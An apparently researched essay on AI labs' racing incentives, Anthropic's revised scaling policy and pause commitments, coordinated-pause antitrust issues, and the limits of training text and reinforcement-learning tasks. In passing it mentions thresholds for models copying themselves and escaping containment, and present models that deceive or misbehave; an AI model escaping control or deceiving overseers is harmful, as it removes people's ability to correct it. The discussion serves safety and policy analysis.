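Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is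 called a Nash equilibrium. Doubling the number of teams halves safety, unless the formula gave more than 1 before the doubling.

Armstrong and colleagues then solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting *e* = 1 and μ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
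|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous in every case tabulated when there are more teams, and also when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions. When every team's capability is public, the second team can threaten to overtake the leader by cutting precautions, so the leader can maintain safety only in proportion to its lead. Its safety level equals that lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 75%.

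As an exception to the result on the number of teams, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and when capability matters far more than risk-taking. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

AI companies in 2026 are closest to the last column, since they publish benchmark scores and customers compare their models daily. In the model, the harm comes from knowing how capable rivals are. The model includes no agreements for anyone to check, so it does not imply that knowing whether a rival has really stopped training is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest escaping the equilibrium through agreements, joint projects and anything else that builds trust. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the 42% in the table to 23%.

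The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams choose their precautions once, that the first success ends the race, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, so it can't represent a month-long pause to fix a sandbox. Its more useful lesson for 2026 is that the leader can be cautious only while the others are some way behind. Anthropic came to a similar view of its own promise to stop.

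### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required protections against theft and escape before further training, and against misuse before release.

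Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". In a footnote, it ruled out using competitors as an excuse, saying that if another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

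In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps its "most notable aspect". The company also expected the commitment to speed up safety work, because it would need to solve safety problems to continue training.

The second version, from October 2024, loosened this a little. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

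#### The revision of February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will act in line with them where it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

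Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a hostile commentary, points out that this promise takes effect only if Anthropic's own leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If a rival catches up, the promise no longer applies.

In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic now promises to stop when *V* is small. That makes the promise easier to believe, because Anthropic will seldom lose much by keeping it. It also makes the promise far weaker, because it doesn't apply when two companies are nearly tied, which is when they have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

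#### The defence and the replies to it

Anthropic defended the change partly on grounds of public safety. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

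In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, the old policy would eventually have required some protections that might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have written easy requirements for the higher levels and claimed to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

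Anthropic also reported that the old policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it had put the level 3 protections into effect in May 2025 without an unreasonable burden. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This record fits the commitment problem rather well, since Anthropic kept the promise while the burden was manageable and revised it when it expected the burden to grow.

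Critics answered that some people had joined the company or defended it in public because of the promise. They added that a company that has dropped one commitment will find it harder to get anyone, including its rivals, to trust the next. Many of the same critics gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break its word. Others thought the vague thresholds were a poor excuse, since Anthropic had written them.

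In the racing model, a team that drops out usually makes the race safer. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, and *e* and μ are as before, going from three teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 33% to zero. Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion about public safety because it assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would take its place. The teams in the model are only as careful as competition allows. Accepting Anthropic's argument requires believing that the company will take more care than its rivals when care puts it at a disadvantage, which is what the original promise was supposed to guarantee.

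Pausing is now mostly at Anthropic's discretion. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require it. Its summer pause and its delay to pretraining are consistent with that. So is Amodei's November essay, which says he believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement makes no exception for competitors, but it leaves the decision to the people who would lose out by stopping.

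### Stopping together

Under an agreement, a company that stops no longer hands its lead to a rival. In the table, A and B would each earn 8 instead of 6. Either could raise that to 10 by cheating, but only if the other didn't find out during the month. Suppose profits build up evenly over the month and B restarts as soon as it catches A training. If B needs three days to catch A, A earns at the rate of 10 for a tenth of the month and 6 for the rest. That comes to 6.4, less than the 8 it would have earned by keeping the agreement. Cheating is profitable only if B needs more than half the month.

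In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the best-known call for such an agreement, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments impose it if the labs did not act quickly. No lab stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

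Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". His objection is about how little researchers could have learned, not about competition. Models at the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

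In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a narrower scheme than having everyone stop at once on a fixed date. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of the work and notified rivals pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Companies already stop on their own after this kind of event. The scheme would extend the stop to their rivals, so that a company does not fall behind because it tested for a problem and found one.

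#### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* took the prisoner's dilemma into account. According to Axios, the letter acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down, so the employees who signed it addressed the US government rather than their employers. A copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July, the day of publication, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, Fortune put the total above 1,200, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

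According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and Anthropic endorsed it. Support from company leaders makes an agreement more likely, but signing the letter did not commit anyone to stop.

In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state politicians called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and outsiders would verify it.

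#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which progress from what one company can do to what only governments can do. In the first, outside evaluators would check whether each company keeps its commitments. The second combines common safety standards with limits on progress that companies in democratic countries would agree on. In the third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

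The first step makes cheating easier to detect, as the example with A and B requires. But A refrained from cheating only because B would restart, and evaluators cannot make that threat. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

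In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects that the company calling for restraint is currently in the lead. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the current ranking, so it helps the leader more than it helps a company in fourth place that hopes to catch up. Even if Amodei is sincere, the companies he most needs to persuade may have the least to gain.

#### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may stop training on its own, but an agreement with rivals to hold back better products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may keep labs from cooperating even where cooperation would clearly do good. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified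 pause. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

Much depends on how a court would classify the agreement. Judges condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without hearing a justification. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they would apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. A pause is harder to defend than research, however, because it may keep products off the market, while sharing test results need not.

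On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Four executives endorsing an idea in public is different from a contract to delay products, and the subscribers would have to show that an agreement existed. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details of a joint pause, such as dates and the size of training runs. A company that pauses alone avoids this risk, so the law encourages solo pauses, which companies have the least reason to prolong.

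Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. If he is right, the companies are hesitating less because of the law than they have implied, and more because they are unwilling to give up a lead.

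An American waiver would not bind developers in China. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone, and that around 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Amodei's third step is meant to deal with China, and in November he welcomed a White House agreement to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline cannot show whether a laboratory has stopped a training run. Until there is a way to verify that, American companies that slow down together are in the same position as company A when company B continues.

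## How a shortage of text would slow training, and what can replace text

A lab that is short of text gives up less by pausing, because its next model would have improved less. Researchers can estimate how much smaller the improvement would be, since pretraining loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add compute and text.

### How much text a training run needs

If a model has *N* parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and trains on *D* tokens, the compute it needs, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

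*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the token, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With a fixed amount of compute, a company can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

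Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and developers adopted that ratio as a rule of thumb. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 into the formula gives *C* = 0.3*D*², or *D* = √(*C*/0.3). The text a run needs therefore grows with the square root of its compute, so using a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

| Compute (operations) | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
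| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 300 trillion | 15 trillion |

Pretraining compute is growing fourfold a year and web text only 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Fourfold compute requires twice the text, so demand doubles each year while supply hardly changes. In six weeks, web text grows by about a third of one per cent, so a lab short of text would gain almost nothing by waiting for people to write more. It would have to spend the time finding, cleaning or generating text.

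*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text ("overtraining"), because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. For the same compute, a tenfold increase in tokens per parameter takes about 3.2 times as much text. A developer that runs short of text can therefore go from about 200 tokens per parameter back to 20 and use two-thirds less text, but the resulting model is larger and costs more to run.

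### What a limit on text does to the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the pretraining loss. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict the next word of human writing with certainty. The *N* term is the extra error from having a finite number of parameters, and the *D* term is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text. Increasing either quantity reduces only its own term.

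The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the rest of the original study. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

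With these constants, for a lab that has trained on 300 trillion tokens using 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, the *N* term is 0.0126 and the *D* term is 0.0106, so the avoidable part of the loss is 0.0232. A lab with unlimited text would use additional compute to increase parameters and tokens together, but if this lab can find no more text, it can only make the model bigger.

| Compute | Avoidable loss, text capped at 300 trillion tokens | Avoidable loss, text unlimited |
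|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 10 times as much | 0.0162 | 0.0154 |
| 100 times as much | 0.0131 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.0117 | 0.0068 |
| No limit | 0.0106 | 0 |

The lab's progress slows gradually rather than stopping suddenly. Over the first tenfold increase in compute, it still gets about 90% of the improvement that unlimited text would have brought. Over the second it gets about 60%, and over the third about 40%. However much compute it adds, it can never get below 0.0106, which a lab with unlimited text would reach with a little under 100 times the original compute.

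The pattern is nearly the same at lower caps. A lab limited to 41 trillion tokens that moved from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations would also keep nearly nine-tenths of the gain. But its model would have about 20 trillion parameters instead of 6.5 trillion and cost about three times as much per token to run. An early shortage might therefore show up in the cost of running the model before it shows up in the loss.

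These figures probably understate how much a shortage of text would hurt the lab. The formula assumes that a shortage harms models of every size equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on repeated passes over 100 million to 400 million tokens, and found that having less text harmed larger models more. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula predicts loss less accurately the further it is extrapolated from small runs to large ones. All the runs behind it were thousands of times smaller than those in the table.

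### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made their first forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (November 2022) and rebuilt it in 2024.

For the rebuilt version, they estimated the size of Google's index by searching for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was their central estimate, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each of these numbers, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

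They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and they judged that after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. Earlier experiments had suggested that training on the same text more than once could make it worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues used 3 to 5 because the higher figures would waste too much compute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

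The 300 trillion figure therefore already includes repetition. Dividing it by 3 to 5 leaves 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Assuming that a lab could go over the full 300 trillion four times would count repetition twice.

#### When the stock would run out

Villalobos and colleagues compared this stock with the size of training sets, which had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Their median estimate was that developers would be using all of it by 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. They put training compute at that point at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which by the rule of thumb corresponds to 400 trillion tokens, their projection for the stock by then. The date would move to 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, and would have been 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold.

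The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Fortune (2024) gave that earlier forecast as 2026, but Epoch AI gives 2024 in its own comparison. The 2022 version counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, because it assumed that roughly half of such text would come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

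The estimated stock grew about thirtyfold between versions, but the predicted date moved by only four years. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock postpones the date by less than ten months. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to errors in the estimated size of the web, but it depends heavily on demand continuing to grow at that rate.

Epoch AI still showed the 2024 figures on its website in May 2026. It is hard to tell whether the leading labs are now close to the limit, because they seldom publish the size of their training sets. The largest disclosed in 2024 included Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and the 12 trillion reported for DBRX, a model from the software company Databricks. OpenAI and Google did not report the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion from the models' estimated compute.

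If the largest training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026. With the range of growth rates that Villalobos and colleagues give, the figure could be between 52 trillion and 137 trillion. That range overlaps with the 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, so a frontier lab in 2026 could plausibly have used most of the good public text at least once. But this is an extrapolation from old data, and a lab that had used all the text once could still use it again.

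A single lab may also run short of usable text before the total stock runs out. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Keeping 10% to 40% of that leaves 13 trillion to 52 trillion. A company that wants more has to crawl the web itself, and some sites will refuse it access. Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were reportedly struggling to improve their models through pretraining when the leading models seemed to have used only about 15 trillion tokens. If a shortage of text was the cause, those companies had run short of text they could get and wanted to use, because most of the estimated stock was still unused.

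### Using the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training set. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much additional epochs improve a model. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

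They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)).

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass. *R*\*, estimated at about 15, controls how fast repeated text loses its value. Each repetition is worth about one-fifteenth less than the one before it, and the formula approximates the sum of these values.

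| Epochs | Value, in fresh text, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Suppose a lab has 41 trillion distinct tokens and plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which requires 129 trillion tokens. It would need a little over three epochs, which by the formula are worth about 123 trillion fresh tokens. On these figures, repetition alone would let the lab increase its compute tenfold with hardly any penalty.

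#### Newer and less generous estimates

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained some models on fresh text and others on repeated text, then found how much fresh text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. A token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, so repeating text once is nearly as good as adding fresh text.

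After that, the value of repeated tokens fell much faster than Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated. In models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, by the fourth or fifth epoch, while the older formula gives 88% at five epochs. In models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten epochs.

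Chai and Xiong also found that more compute can make a model worse when the amount of text is fixed. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted curves put the lowest loss at a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, any way of using more compute than that raised the loss, because the model was memorising its training text. In separate runs, also with a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. A lab that makes its models larger without finding more text may therefore have to repeat its text fewer times.

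Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about model size. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million parameters, they calculated that four epochs are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 fresh tokens per parameter. They recommend fewer epochs for larger models and for models with more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong, however, found that repetition works better when there is more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong think the results differ because Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula, in which a tiny error in the loss produces a large error in the value.

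The disagreement matters for frontier labs because many of their models are overtrained, meaning they are trained on a lot of text per parameter. Nobody has published a test at their scale. Training for two or three epochs looks safe on all these results, but relying on ten or more does not.

### Getting more from each token

The harm from repetition depends partly on how developers train. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model they could build from only 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. With the usual settings, the loss eventually rose when they added epochs or parameters, as it did for Chai and Xiong. They then increased the weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger penalty, the loss kept falling as the model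 grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.

They reduced the error further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a lower error than a single model of any size could reach. By combining all these methods, they estimated, they could match the best result from the usual recipe with 5.17 times less text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they could train one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and keep 83% of the benefit.

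The gain was larger when a pretrained model received further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion. So a shortage of specialised text may be easier to manage than it appears from the token counts.

Others have built on this approach. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. To keep a model from relying on memorised phrases, Xu and colleagues trained it on text with random words hidden as well as on the complete text. Added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text, for training sets of between 200 million and 400 million tokens.

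Some apparent gains come from comparison with a weak baseline. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) proposed making better use of scarce text with diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage on 100 million tokens with ordinary weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88 (lower is better). When they used strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's was 3.42. Most of the benefit of diffusion had come from preventing memorisation, which strong weight decay can also do in standard models.

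All these methods save text by using more compute. An ensemble of eight models takes eight training runs, and hiding words increases the compute needed for every training step. A lab short of text could therefore use these methods only if it had plenty of chips. The main experiments used only 100 million to 400 million tokens, whereas Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. Kim and colleagues predict from their formulas that the savings would persist with more text, but they tested this only at small scales.

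### Text written by models

A lab can also have its models write more text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues, or about 36.5 trillion a year. Most of that text is useless for training, but the volume shows that quantity is not the problem with synthetic data.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether rewriting existing text helps training. They started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents and had another model rewrite each document in the style of an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites, and measured its loss on real web text. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which was as good as having 1.48 times as much real text. The gain had levelled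 off by 32 rewrites per document.

The researchers got better results with another method, splitting each document into pieces and inserting the second model's explanations of how one piece led to the next. This helped as much as having 1.80 times as much real text, and the benefit showed less sign of levelling off. Both methods also added to the benefit of ensembles.

The model that wrote the synthetic text, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on trillions of tokens. Some of the gain could therefore have come from its wider knowledge, which would not help a frontier lab that has no stronger model to learn from. The researchers think this explains only some of the gain, partly because earlier work found that models can improve by training on their own rewrites.

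Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about rewriting. They had a small model paraphrase each document up to 16 times and found that the benefit shrank quickly as the trained model grew. Their formula suggests that paraphrasing does not help models with 7 billion parameters or more. But the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters, so they are extrapolating more than tenfold, and a stronger paraphraser might have given a different result. In earlier experiments they cite, mixing in about 30% rephrased text made pretraining five to ten times faster.

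#### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models' output becomes more uniform and less realistic as each generation trains on text written by the previous one. Villalobos and colleagues summarise the 2023 work by Shumailov and colleagues that found this effect.

Suppose a fact appears in 1% of human-written sentences, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on the second model's output. Larger samples delay the loss, but the rarest facts and phrasings still disappear first.

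The developer can remedy this by adding the 100 new sentences to the original human text instead of replacing it, so that the fact remains available to every later model. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on accumulating both kinds of data. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the mixture lowered the loss on real text at every number of rewrites they tried, although they tested only one generation.

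Collapse is therefore mainly a danger to a developer that discards its human text or can't tell it apart from machine-written text. The second problem has probably grown since 2022, as more of what a crawler collects comes from AI. Even if mixing in human text prevents collapse, additional synthetic text can stop helping, as it did in the rewriting experiments.

Synthetic data works best where software can check it, as it can with code and mathematical proofs but not with most ordinary writing. A developer can generate many programs or proofs, run them through tests or a proof checker, and keep the ones that pass. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves olympiad geometry problems, was trained entirely on generated examples.

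### Private, licensed and non-text data

Villalobos and colleagues counted only public text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that developers have relied mostly on the public web. Far more text sits in private messages, closed platforms and company files.

Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that social media and other closed platforms hold around a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about as many. Adding this text to the public web could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that any lab could use most of the added text. Training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Competing companies also own different parts of the data, and much of it is low-quality.

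Licensing gives a lab the legal right to use an archive, but it adds less new text than one might expect from the price, because much of a newspaper's archive may already be on the open web. Paying people to write more is too expensive on a large scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of expert material.

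Images and video are harder to assess as substitutes for text. Counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Those totals are of the same order as the text on the web, but a language model may learn much less from a second of video than from 30 tokens of good prose. Computer code has proved more useful. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language.

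The table converts the gains into time, assuming demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. It leaves out repetition because the 300 trillion figure already includes it.

| Substitute | Evidence | Worth, as a multiple of the text | Delay to the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 200 million tokens | 5.2 | 23 months |
| Hiding words in the text | 200 to 400 million tokens | 1.3 | 4 months |
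| Rewriting documents | 200 million tokens | 1.5 | 5 months |
| Inserting explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.8 | 8 months |
| Private messages and platforms | Rough estimate of the stock | Depends on quality and access | At most about 18 months |

The delays in every row but the last are based on the assumption that results from tiny experiments would hold at the frontier, which may be optimistic. The delays also can't simply be added together, because some of the methods may overlap. Even so, a lab that began to run short of text would have several ways to keep going for a year or two, most of which would require more compute. A shortage would be more likely to gradually increase the compute needed for progress than to force a sudden stop.

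### A shortage of tasks instead of text

The data-shortage explanation is more plausible if the shortage is of tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) rather than text. The pauses in the summer of 2026 mostly affected RL, and a lab with all the text it wanted could still lack enough sound tasks to make a very large RL run worthwhile.

Models use up tasks differently from text. RL moves a model towards its better-scoring attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Suppose a model makes eight pass-or-fail attempts at each task. If it has a 50% chance of passing each time, the eight attempts will almost certainly include both passes and failures. If it has a 99% chance, all eight will usually pass, and the model will learn from the task only about 8% of the time. If it has a one in a thousand chance, all eight will usually fail, and it will learn from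 the task less than 1% of the time.

A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. As models improve, engineers have to replace the tasks that have become too easy with new ones, which tend to be longer and harder to score. A task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to write, and checking whether a model has done it properly may be even harder.

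Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its environments, in the spring of 2026, is the best public evidence that such a shortage could occur. During the freeze, the company had a limited supply of new, reliable tasks, however many unvetted ones it had. Supplying labs with tasks is also a business. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Epoch AI forecast, left the institute to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual work environments and training data for AI developers. This suggests that there is demand for good environments, but not that the leading labs are short of them.

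OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs continued. In explaining the decision, it said it wanted more evidence of alignment first and did not mention a shortage of tasks. The same decision would make equal sense for a company with too few good tasks.

The same events at Anthropic also provide evidence against a shortage. The company was making environments quickly but lacked the capacity to check them. It can expand that capacity with more staff, better tools and more compute, whereas nobody can quickly expand the stock of human writing. Its review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, which presumably left most of them sound. In the summer, Anthropic switched off its higher-risk environments for several weeks. A company badly short of tasks would have been reluctant to do that, although these environments may have been a small share of the total.

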